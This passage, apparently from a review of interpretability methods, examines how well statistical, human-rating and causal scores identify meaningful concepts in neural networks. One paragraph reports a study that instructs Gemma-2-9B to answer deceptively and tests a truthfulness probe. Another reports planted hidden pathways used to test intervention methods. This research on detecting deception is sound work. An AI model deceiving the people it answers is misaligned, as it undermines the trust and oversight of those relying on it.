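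The second row shows a weakness in the human tests. Its words come from property listings, a real type of document in the newspaper, but few people could recognise it from the words alone. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, therefore let people read the documents. Each annotator studied seven documents and 15 keywords for a topic, named the topic, and judged how well seven more documents fitted that name. A topic scored well if people's judgments matched how strongly the model had assigned those documents to it.

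NPMI had almost no relationship with this result, with rank correlations between −0.18 and 0.01 across 24 topics from Wikipedia and 24 from summaries of US legislation. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier positive correlations, because NPMI uses only the top words and the new test also depends on the documents. The best language model reached 0.51 on one of the four comparisons, but most of the models' results were much lower. When the researchers compared one annotator with the rest, the correlations were only 0.09 to 0.41, so there was little agreement for any score to predict.

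### Predicting which units people understand

Research on image networks has produced a much larger set of human judgments. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected about 76,000 usable responses on 767 units from nine networks. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Testing all of one network's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000.

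The researchers tried to predict the results from activations alone. They expected people to do better on units that respond to one small, well-defined part of an image, and on units that are active on few images. Neither property reliably predicted human accuracy. The second property, sparsity, is particularly relevant to sparse autoencoders because their training rewards it. However, ordinary units are much less sparse than latents, so the result may not carry over.

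In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) defined the interpretability index of a unit or direction as the average similarity between pairs of the five images that most activate it. They mainly measured similarity with LPIPS, which passes both images through a separate network and compares the activations at several layers. The designers of LPIPS had fitted its weights to people's judgments of which images look alike.

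Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against the human data by using it to do the participants' task, which was to choose the new image closest to one of the strongly activating ones. It predicted people's choices moderately well for the early layers of one network, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but less well for later layers. This check supports LPIPS as a measure of similarity more than it supports the index. They then used the index to argue that directions found by K-means are more interpretable than single neurons, but they could not confirm this with the same human data, which covered only single units.

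Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, turned the participants' task itself into a score. As in Paulo and Belrose's embedding score for text, Δ(q) is the average similarity of a new image q to strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the others, which here are weakly activating images. If q⁺ is the new image that activates the unit strongly and q⁻ is the other one, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

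p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

The function σ converts any number to a probability, and α controls how quickly the probability rises. Suppose q⁺ has similarities of 0.7 and 0.3 to the two groups, so Δ(q⁺) = 0.4, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.3 and 0.5, so Δ(q⁻) = −0.2. The difference is 0.6, so with α = 5, p is σ(5 × 0.6) = σ(3), or about 0.95. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

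The similarities come from DreamSim, an ensemble of several image networks fine-tuned on human judgments of similarity. Zimmermann and colleagues set α using 5% of the units with human results and left the rest of the method fixed.

The score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for averages over whole networks. Each unit had only about 30 responses, and the researchers estimated that the resulting noise would limit even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.82 on individual units.

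They also tested the score on new units. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from each of two networks, then recruited 236 people. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units. The correlation was 0.85, although choosing extreme units makes a high correlation more likely.

With this support, they scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that units tended to be less interpretable in networks with better classification accuracy. That conclusion depends on the score matching human judgments in hundreds of networks for which nobody has collected any.

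### Clarity and monosemanticity

Other scores use an outside model to compare a unit's examples without simulating a human task. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collect the images that most activate each neuron. They crop each image to the part that activates the neuron, so that two photographs don't seem similar just because both have grass in the background. They turn the crops into vectors with an outside model such as CLIP, which places images and captions in the same space. SemanticLens uses these vectors to calculate scores for clarity, polysemanticity (a neuron responding to several unrelated concepts) and redundancy.

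Clarity is worth separating from polysemanticity because a neuron's top images can have a low average similarity either when they are only vaguely related or when they show more than one clear concept. Suppose a neuron's top images are two cats and two cars, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between a cat and a car. Two of the six pairs score 0.9 and four score 0.1, so the average is 0.37. Another neuron with four vaguely related images could have the same average, but a person could easily describe the first neuron as "cats and cars" and would struggle to describe the second.

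Pach and colleagues (2025) introduced the monosemanticity score, which applies a similar idea to sparse autoencoders for image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the similarity between the images that activate a latent, weighted by how strongly they activate it. For example, suppose three images have activations of 1, 1 and 0.1, and each pair's weight is the product of its two activations. If the first two images have a similarity of 0.8 and the other two pairs have similarities of 0.2, the weighted average is 0.70, compared with 0.40 without weights.

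Klotz and colleagues averaged this score over all the latents in trained autoencoders, an untrained one and a set of random activations. The averages were similar, so the score barely distinguished the trained autoencoders from the other two. They also tested a measure, which needs no outside model, of whether the latents preserve which images are close together in the original embeddings. It was higher for the untrained autoencoder. This result is not very surprising, because random projections tend to preserve distances, but it makes the measure useless for finding latents that correspond to human concepts.

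The result for monosemanticity is harder to interpret. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, annotators saw patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as in those for neurons. If the same happens with images, a score that tracks human ratings perfectly should also be high for an untrained autoencoder. Human ratings would then fail to distinguish trained from untrained autoencoders, just as the score does. Averaging the score over a dictionary may also hide useful differences between latents, since Pach and colleagues designed it for individual latents.

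### Using people's existing labels

Klotz and colleagues propose comparing latents with labels people have already given to images. Their data include photographs of birds with annotations such as "striped belly", and everyday scenes with lists of the objects present. They measure how well a latent matches a label by F1, which combines the share of activating images that have the label with the share of labelled images that activate the latent. Suppose 50 images are labelled "striped belly", and a latent activates on 40 images, 30 of which have that label. The shares are then 0.75 and 0.60, and F1 is 0.67.

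Several latents may split one concept, for instance by each responding to striped bellies on a different kind of bird. The researchers therefore also match each label to a group of up to three latents. They choose the best latent, set aside the labelled images it covers, and look for another latent to cover the rest. A larger dictionary is more likely to match a label by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

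These scores clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. But a latent matched to striped bellies may actually respond to branches, if striped birds usually appear on them. To test for such accidental matches, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one labelled respect, such as a plain or striped belly. They checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as expected.

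For one type of autoencoder on the bird images, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded much less reliably to the edits. Across autoencoders trained on the everyday scenes, label matching and response to edits were roughly uncorrelated when groups of latents were allowed, and negatively correlated with single latents. Even agreement with human labels can therefore be a poor guide to what a latent responds to.

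The method needs no new ratings, but it does need labels, and it cannot rate a concept the annotators never listed. A score based on labels can still agree with what people see, as Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. They wanted to know whether latents with the same number in two autoencoders, trained on different image models, represented the same concept. Their alignment score, which relies partly on ImageNet's category labels, tests whether a classifier built on latents in one autoencoder still works with the corresponding latents in the other.

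Eight volunteers, recruited from among colleagues and relatives, completed 2,063 trials. In each trial, they saw the top images for one latent and chose which of two other sets was more similar. One set came from the supposed counterpart and the other from a random latent. They chose the counterpart 66.5% of the time when the alignment score was high, 58.6% when it was low, and 51.7% when the researchers had not trained the autoencoders to align. The score therefore partly predicted people's choices, but even the high-scoring pairs were often hard to recognise.

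### Where the successful scores get their information

Activations alone cannot determine human ratings. If someone kept every activation vector but shuffled the images they belong to, the distances between activations, silhouette, explained variance and stability would all stay the same. But each cluster would now contain a random mixture of images, and people would find it meaningless. A score that ignores the inputs can therefore predict human ratings only if networks tend to place inputs that people consider similar close together.

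Label-free scores may still be useful for real networks. Jedryszek and Crook found that stability helped them locate interpretable latents in Boltz-1, although a language model, not people, judged interpretability. But sparsity and localisation did not predict human accuracy on image units, and topic models with better held-out likelihood tended to have worse topics.

Scores that compare the inputs have the missing information. The strongest result, a correlation of 0.80 for the Machine Interpretability Score, also relied on DreamSim, an outside model shaped by people's similarity judgments. This fits the idea that scores succeed because they incorporate human judgment. However, the score also used the same images and the same kind of task as the participants, which probably helped. To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the calculation with similarities from the studied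 network's own activations instead of DreamSim. If the correlation stayed near 0.80, the outside model would not explain the score's success.

Outside information is not enough to make a score predict human ratings well. NPMI used word counts from millions of Wikipedia articles but correlated only modestly with human ratings. Paulo and Belrose's embedding score followed human accuracy closely only after extra training. The outside model seems to need to measure similarity much as people do for the task.

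If that is right, a score that predicts human ratings spares researchers from collecting new ones but still depends on earlier human judgments. DreamSim was trained on human judgments about ordinary images, so there is little reason to expect it to work on radio signals or protein structures. Researchers in those fields would first need to collect judgments from people who understand the data.

### The missing test of the silhouette

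None of these studies compares the silhouette with human ratings of the same clusters. Gagolewski and colleagues compared clusterings that maximise the silhouette with divisions made by experts, but that tests whether the index finds the right groups of points, not whether people can recognise a concept in them. The difficulty of choosing the number of clusters for models like BERT doesn't show whether the silhouette predicts human ratings either, because it could still rank the most meaningful clusters highest when the number is wrong.

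Dalvi and colleagues' study of BERT would be a good place to start, because annotators have already judged a sample of its clusters. Researchers could calculate each cluster's average silhouette and check whether the ones judged meaningful score higher. With only 36 rejected clusters, the silhouette would have to rank a meaningful cluster above a rejected one about 60% of the time for the result to be distinguishable from chance. A better experiment would include more poor clusters and some random groups. It should also account for cluster size, because very small clusters can be easy to name but of little interest.

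Explained variance requires a different experiment because it usually rates a whole dictionary. Researchers would need human ratings of latents from many dictionaries, preferably with the same size and sparsity, to see whether dictionaries with better reconstruction also have more meaningful latents. Chang and colleagues' experiment is the closest precedent, and its result suggests that researchers shouldn't assume such a link.

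### From many concepts to one

A score can correlate highly with human ratings across many concepts and still be wrong about individual ones. If scores and ratings both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.8, a concept with an above-average score has about an 80% chance of an above-average human rating. With a correlation of 0.4, the chance is 63%, compared with 50% for a score unrelated to the ratings.

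Average scores can be more reliable than individual ones because individual errors tend to cancel. This helps explain why the Machine Interpretability Score had a correlation with human ratings of 0.98 for networks but 0.80 for units. Averaging doesn't remove errors that run in the same direction, however. NPMI scored obscure topics too highly, and these were especially common in D-VAE, so the model's average gave it a misleading lead.

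Volunteers in Dhimoila and colleagues' experiment chose correctly 66.5% of the time on average, but their success varied widely between latents. By a rough calculation from the study's statistical model, people would choose correctly less than 40% of the time for a high-scoring latent one standard deviation below average, and more than 90% of the time for one equally far above it.

Even a perfect prediction of human accuracy would only be as informative as the task used to measure that accuracy. The Machine Interpretability Score comes close to the best possible correlation, but it predicts how people do with the images that activate a unit most and least. In the 2023 experiments on image networks, accuracy fell sharply when the strongly activating image came from the 99th percentile instead of the very top, even though such an image still activates the unit more than 99% of images do. Units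 that people understood well from the most extreme images were not necessarily easy to understand in this harder version, so a high score for a single unit is little evidence of how well people would understand the rest of its behaviour.

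## Whether the scores find concepts that affect the model's output

Cluster separation, stability, reconstruction and human ratings all describe a layer's activations or the inputs that produce them. Whether a concept affects the output also depends on the later layers, which none of these scores measures. To test this effect, researchers can change the activation and run the rest of the model. They usually either remove a latent's contribution (ablation) or add a multiple of its direction (steering).

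### Two networks with the same recorded data

Suppose networks A and B have the same layer, which contains two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that are equal for every input. Three inputs give the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). After this layer, A outputs x₁ and B outputs x₂, so both networks output 1, 2 and 3.

The candidate concept x₁ has the same silhouette, explained variance and stability in both networks, because the activations are identical. People who rate x₁ see the same inputs for both, so their ratings can't differ. Recording the outputs doesn't help either, since x₁ has a correlation of 1 with the output in each network.

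If the researcher sets x₁ to zero, the activations become (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3). Network A now outputs 0 every time, while network B still outputs 1, 2 and 3, so the candidate determines network A's output but has no effect on network B's.

### What recorded outputs leave open

These two networks are a simple case of the limit that Guo and colleagues proved. Recorded data only show how the output varies along directions in which the activations vary. If an edit moves the activation in some other direction, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

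In symbols, let H be the activation and F(H) the output. An edit changes H to H + Δ(H), and ū is the average edit. Let V be the set of all directions that can be built from differences between activations that occur. Take any vector ζ perpendicular to V, and any activation h₀ that occurs, and define another possible response:

F_ζ(h) = F(h) + ζᵀ(h − h₀)

The added term is zero for every activation that occurs, so F and F_ζ produce the same recorded data. But the edit's average effect differs between them by ūᵀζ. If ū is not in V, we can choose ζ to make this difference any number.

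In the example, V is the diagonal x₁ = x₂. With ζ = (−1, 1), the added term is x₂ − x₁, which turns network A into network B. Setting x₁ to zero changes (x₁, x₂) by (−2, 0) on average, so ūᵀζ = 2. The average effect is therefore −2 in network A and 0 in network B.

The proof assumes that the edit is added to the activation and that the rest of the network runs as usual. The recorded output must be the network's own, apart from rescaling and random noise that averages to zero. F must be smooth, and the edits and gradients must have finite average squared size. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the researcher cannot rule out F_ζ in advance, because adding a linear term to a possible response always gives another possible response.

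The argument doesn't apply if the activations vary in every direction, because V is then the whole space. A large, varied collection of text might come close to this. But Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, to keep differences between answers from dominating the results. Their evaluation groups had at most eleven prompts each, so V had at most ten dimensions, and almost the whole length of a typical steering edit lay outside it.

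Researchers who have the model's weights can also avoid the problem by computing F for activations that never occurred, because the theorem limits only what they can learn from recorded data.

### Gradients against associations

The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate of the activation. Guo and colleagues use it to define the attribution of an edit:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H)]

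In network A, the gradient is (1, 0). Setting x₁ to zero changes the activation (2, 2) by (−2, 0), so the predicted change in the output is −2. In network B, the gradient is (0, 1), so the predicted change is 0. Both predictions are correct. One backward pass gives the gradients for every latent on a prompt, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each latent.

They compared these predictions with those of a linear probe, which fits a straight line relating a latent's score at the last token of the prompt to the recorded outputs. The slope of the line is used to predict the effect of any edit. For x₁ the slope is 1 in both networks, so the probe's predictions are correct for A but wrong for B.

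Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They ablated latents one at a time and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer. Among the ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the log-probability would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17–35%.

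Random guessing would get 50%, but the probe's result looks worse than it is because the comparison counts a prediction of no change as an error. The probe reads only the last token, and it predicts no change for the many latents that are never active there. When Guo and colleagues gave the probe an average over all the tokens, it nearly always predicted a change. The predicted sign was then the opposite of the attribution's for 40–54% of latents on three models, which is roughly what guessing would give, and for about one in six on Llama.

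In the "Turkish" example, the gradient predicted both results approximately. It predicted a rise of 0.012 standard deviations in the log-probability for the top-ranked latent, whose removal barely changed the probability, and the actual rise was 0.015. For the 23rd-ranked latent, it predicted a rise of 0.224, and the actual rise was 0.201.

Guo and colleagues also checked which score could be used to pick out the latent with the strongest steering effect. They tested 28 combinations of model and task, and choosing a latent at random would find it in about 3.3 of them.

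| Latents ranked by | Small steering step | Step equal to the latent's highest activation | Five times that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| Statistical importance score | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Size of the probe's slope | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The importance score had selected these latents, but it did no better than chance at finding the strongest among them. The attribution's perfect result for small steps is almost mathematically guaranteed, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step. Its decline in the other columns is more informative, because people who steer models often use large steps.

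On prompts not used in the selection, removing sets of latents chosen by attribution had a larger effect than removing sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations. It had a larger effect than removing sets chosen by the importance score in 23 of the 28, but the average difference was not clearly different from zero after accounting for variation between tasks. Some statistical scores may therefore find influential groups of latents even if they rank the individual latents badly.

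Gradients can also mispredict the effect of a full ablation. In one of the paper's small examples, the activation is a single number, 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the output is x²/4. Setting the number to zero lowers the output by 1 half of the time, so the average effect is −0.5. The gradient at 2 is 1, which predicts a fall of 2 there and a fall of 1 on average, twice the true effect. The probe's straight line gives exactly −0.5, because the ablation moves the activation from one recorded value to another.

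Something similar happened in Gemma-2-9B with a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language. The gradients predicted that removing either of two sets of ten latents would make "Italian" more likely, but removing either set made it less likely.

### Latents that detect and latents that drive

A latent can be associated with a word because it responds to the word in the input or because it makes the model produce that word. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They first applied the model's output weights to each latent's decoder direction to find the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20.

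For the output score, they amplified the latent while the model read "In my experience," and looked at the best-ranked of the 20 tokens. If that token has rank r among N tokens and probability p, then

P = (1 − r/N) p

and the output score is the increase in P caused by the amplification. For a token near the top of the ranking, P is almost the same as its probability.

One latent in layer 8 had forms of "primary" as its top tokens, an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had forms of "hair" as its top tokens, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

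Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer. In the first half of the model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and latents in between usually scored low on both. Very few of the sampled latents scored high on both.

This is a problem for anyone who names latents from the texts that activate them. The "hair" latent responds to something other than the word "hair", so its activating texts might suggest a different name than its effect does. However, a low input score doesn't mean people would find a latent meaningless. They might easily recognise a latent that responds to sarcasm, even if it doesn't promote any of the words that activate it.

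*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and scores for how well a description predicts the effect of intervening on the latent. Latents that were harder to explain by their inputs were, on average, slightly easier to explain by their effects.

Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose latents for steering, and tested the result on AxBench, a standard steering benchmark. A language-model judge rates the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and is fluent (L). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

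Steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/L)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any of the three ratings is zero, the score is zero, so a model can't score well by just repeating the word "hair".

Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another, gains of 86% and 21%. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their results with the lower scores that AxBench reported for sparse autoencoders. Asking the model to include the concept scored about 1.07, so even well-chosen latents were a weak way to control it.

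Across several steering methods and tasks, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the latents with the highest statistical association scores were not the best to steer with.

### Interpretability scores and steering

These comparisons concern individual latents, but Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared whole dictionaries in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. For each autoencoder, they calculated an average automated interpretability score and an average AxBench steering score.

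They measured the agreement between the two with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that the more interpretable of two autoencoders also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relationship is real, but someone who chose an autoencoder for steering by its interpretability would often choose the wrong one.

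The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 latents active at once. With about 520 active it was −0.22, although a correlation this far from zero could easily arise by chance with 15 autoencoders. The average across the six sparsity levels was only 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. The overall relationship may therefore exist partly because sparser autoencoders tend to do better on both scores.

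Wang and colleagues next selected the latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions. They amplified each latent and measured how much the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens changed, in either direction. Steering with the selected latents raised the average score from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the model. They tried several groups of latents for each autoencoder and kept the best group, which probably makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it is.

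They report that the correlation with interpretability disappeared after this selection (τ = −0.07). But this coefficient relates interpretability to the percentage by which selection improved each autoencoder's steering score, not to the score after selection. More interpretable autoencoders might gain no more than others and still steer better afterwards, because they started ahead. The result shows that interpretability doesn't predict which autoencoders benefit from selection, but not that it is irrelevant among the most effective latents. Because each score is an average over an autoencoder's latents, the result also doesn't show whether the most interpretable latents within an autoencoder steer best.

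### Stable concepts and random controls

Removing almost anything from a network changes its output a little, so a measured effect needs a baseline, as a silhouette score does. A natural baseline is the effect of removing randomly chosen latents instead.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* applied this control to concepts that had already passed a stability test. The model was a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the amount of future price movement that option prices suggest, for a fund that tracks the US stock market. Its inputs have known meanings, unlike a language model's, so the researchers could specify in advance which concepts to look for.

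Five families of concepts reappeared when the autoencoder was retrained with different seeds: moneyness (how an option's agreed price compares with the fund's current price), the current price itself, interest rates, and two measures of the shape of earlier volatility. Linear probes could also read four descriptors other than moneyness from the latents, explaining 27–49% of the descriptors' variation in new data.

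The researchers then patched latents by replacing each one's activity and measuring the change in the forecast. Latents for moneyness had 4.49 times the effect of random ones (p < 0.001). The other four stable families had no more effect than random latents. The network therefore measurably used only one of the five concepts selected by stability and readability.

Skew, one of the measures of earlier volatility, was a partial exception. Patching it together with moneyness had a larger interaction effect than patching most of 300 random pairs (p = 0.030). Skew may therefore matter only in combination with moneyness, which a test of one latent at a time would miss. If the researchers tried many combinations, though, one result at this level would not be strong evidence.

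Stable latents can still matter more on average, as the masking test on GPT-2 found, even if many of them do nothing.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used random controls to study a truthfulness probe. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and showed it factual statements, to which it replied "True" or "False". They ranked 16,384 latents by how closely their directions matched the probe's, then used gradients to rank them separately by how sensitive the answer was to each one. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents, though chance would give fewer than one.

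Ablating 16 latents that were high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it for 27%. Ablating latents that were high only on the probe's list changed 6% of answers, and ablating random latents changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablation had not simply broken it. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was much smaller, with 12% of answers changed for latents high on both lists and 8.5% for those high only on the probe's list. Ablating random latents still changed 1%. Being close to the probe's direction was some evidence that a latent affected the answer, but many latents on the probe's list had little effect.

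In one test with 800 statements, removing the latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The removal took away evidence for "True" without making the model any more accurate. A researcher who looked only at the number of changed answers might have thought that the latents controlled honesty.

### Causal tests that need no labels

A method can test causal relevance only if it examines how a concept affects the model's output, whether or not it uses human labels. Gradients, ablation and steering do this without labels. The measure that Wang and colleagues used to select latents requires only the model, the latent and some text, so a computer could run it on every latent in a dictionary. It would correctly distinguish network A from network B, which even perfect raters could not do if they saw only the inputs.

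So some label-free criteria measure causal effect. Scores computed only from recorded activations do not, and neither does any human judgment based on the same records, such as ratings of examples.

People still have to decide which effects matter. Guo and colleagues needed prompts with a known answer, and Tiwari and colleagues chose a task with two possible replies. A score for any change in the next token avoids this choice, but it can't distinguish a latent that changes the facts in an answer from one that changes its punctuation. People can also rate effects instead of inputs by reading what the model writes while someone steers it. These ratings would be evidence about causal relevance because they depend on an intervention.

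### When ablation and steering disagree

Ablation can miss a latent's role. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that a language model adopts, gives two reasons for preferring steering to ablation. Several latents may carry the same information, so the model can still get it from the others when one is removed. The model may also take the information from more than one token, so that removing it at one position makes no difference. The study steers in both directions to see what each latent promotes and suppresses.

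Steering has the opposite weakness, because it can produce an effect with a latent that the model never activates for that purpose. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found clear cases in a small artificial network with known true features. The network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along the same line. Ignoring sign, a latent on that line has the right direction for both features, but it is active for only one of them. Removing the latent has exactly zero effect when the other feature is present, but subtracting the latent's direction pushes the network strongly towards that other feature.

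The same caveat applies to tests on synthetic data that count a true feature as recovered if some latent has nearly the same direction. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of 22 features recovered this way had a matching latent that was never active when the feature was present. In a poorly trained one, 17 of 22 did. Ablation would be the better test for someone who wants to monitor these features, and steering for someone who wants to control them.

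A strong effect on the model's output doesn't show that a latent is a true feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, dictionaries whose directions stayed close to their random starting points did as well at causal editing as fully trained ones.

### Edits outside the normal range

Setting x₁ to zero in the activation (2, 2) gives (0, 2), which no input produces. An intervention like this shows what the network does in an artificial state, where it may behave differently than it does normally.

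Suppose network C outputs x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.1). On ordinary inputs x₁ and x₂ are equal, so the ReLU term is zero and the output is x₂, as in network B. When a researcher sets x₁ to zero, the ReLU term switches on and the output drops to 0.1. By this test, network C looks almost the same as network A, although x₁ contributes nothing to its ordinary output. The gradient gives the correct answer because a very small change to x₁ doesn't switch the ReLU term on.

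Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such unnatural states are common. In their geometric example, all the activations lie within a disc of radius r centred on the origin, and (r, 0) and (0, r) are two points on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, 41% farther than the edge. They also found that three widely used methods, including replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, moved the activations of real models away from their normal distribution.

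Grant and colleagues call such a shift harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Whether a shift is harmless or pernicious depends on what the researcher wants to claim. In network C, setting x₁ to zero is a good way to lower the output, but it would mislead a researcher who took it as evidence that the network normally relies on x₁.

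Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect the pernicious cases by measuring how far an edited activation lies from normal ones. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. They then repeated each intervention with the pathways disabled to see which successes had depended on them.

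One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". On this task, the distance to the nearest normal activation was worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on a hidden pathway. Such a success had a larger distance than a genuine one only 21–46% of the time. The problem got worse when Liu and Chen used an algorithm to find the direction that best changed the answer. When the planted pathways involved neurons going outside their normal range, 81–100% of the algorithm's successes on this task relied mainly on those pathways. Optimising a causal score can therefore go wrong in much the same way as optimising the silhouette.

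A test of the later layers, which also needs no labels, was more successful. It repeats the intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range seen in ordinary runs that end in the same answer. It then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In network C, the ReLU term is always zero in ordinary runs, so the test would hold it at zero and the output would return to x₂. In the language models, the test correctly told apart hidden-pathway and genuine successes in 82–100% of comparisons when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual, the figure fell to 39–70% on the three larger models.

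Liu and Chen then applied the test to models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when the search deliberately avoided the direction the model was known to use. Ordinary interventions may therefore rarely have this problem, although the test would have missed most pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is abnormal.

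## Procedures that combine statistical, human and causal tests

Because no single test covers structure, meaning and causal effect, researchers combine several, often screening candidates with an easy test before running a more demanding one. Each test helps only if it rules out something the others don't.

### Three tests of the same idea

Goudarzi and colleagues tested structure, meaning and response to a change in their study of mathematical reasoning. Eight language models each solved the same 3,800 problems from five sources. The researchers ran each finished solution through the model again and recorded each network part's activity, as well as its activity multiplied by gradient size. They clustered the solutions by these measurements, separately for each of the 40 pairs of model and source, and used the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, from 5 to 12.

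In the first test, the researchers compared each clustering with 200 random partitions that had the same cluster sizes. The real clustering had the higher silhouette every time, so p was 1/201 in all 40 cases, the lowest value that 200 partitions allow. However, the average silhouette was only 0.204, and K-means beats random partitions even when the data points are spread along a line without gaps. The researchers also clustered the solutions by their words alone, and those clusters passed in all 40 cases too. The two groupings were very different, with about 82% of the word-based clusters coming mainly from one topic, compared with 37% of the activation-based ones. Because both passed, the first test can't show which grouping better describes how the models reason.

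In the second test, two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, read the five solutions nearest the centre of each cluster and tried to name a shared approach. A cluster counted as coherent if at least four of the five solutions followed the approach and the name was more specific than the topic. Claude accepted 185 of the 225 clusters (82%) and GPT-5.4 accepted 174 (77%). They accepted only 5 (6%) and 9 (11%), respectively, of 80 control groups, each with five random solutions from other clusters. The controls show that the models weren't finding a shared approach in just any group, though how well language-model judges agree with people varies between tasks.

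This doesn't show that the approaches form separate clusters. If they changed gradually across the space, five neighbouring solutions would still have more in common than five scattered ones. Showing the judges the word-based clusters would have been a stricter control.

For the third test, the researchers wrote 100 rewordings of 50 problems and 130 prompts that asked for particular approaches to them. They clustered the new solutions from scratch, so this test didn't use the clusters that the judges had rated. In seven of the eight models, at least 70% of rewordings stayed in the original problem's cluster. In all eight, at least 60% of problems had solutions in different clusters when the requested approach changed.

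These two percentages are hard to compare because a problem counted as changed if any two of its approach prompts landed in different clusters. In the smallest Qwen model, 28% of rewordings left the original cluster. If each approach prompt independently had the same 28% chance of leaving, a problem with three of them would count as changed about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 64%, which is weak evidence that approach prompts have more effect than rewordings. For Ministral-8B, the same calculation gives at most 45%, while the actual figure was 94%.

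The third test also changes only the network's input. A solution that uses a different approach also uses different words, so clusters based on words might pass this test as well. Goudarzi and colleagues suggest the more direct test of disabling the components associated with one approach and checking whether the model gets worse mainly at problems that need that approach.

### Testing a concept on new images

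A fair test of a proposed concept needs examples other than the ones that suggested it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, generate these for neurons in image classifiers. Their method has three steps:

- Select neurons that respond much more strongly to a few images than to a typical one, and collect the 20 images that activate each neuron most.
- Crop the images to the active region, cluster the crops using the silhouette, and have CLIP choose the two best-matching concepts for each cluster from a fixed list.
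- Generate new images of each concept and measure how often they activate the neuron.

The last step uses the activation rate:

AR = (generated images with activation above T) / (all generated images)

Only 1% of the original images exceed the threshold T. For one neuron, the top images suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The activation rates were 0.98 for the coats and 0.26 for the beards, which would be 49 and 13 images out of 50. This difference appeared only in the new images. Even 0.26 is far above the original images' rate of 0.01, perhaps because some of the animals with round beards also had curly coats.

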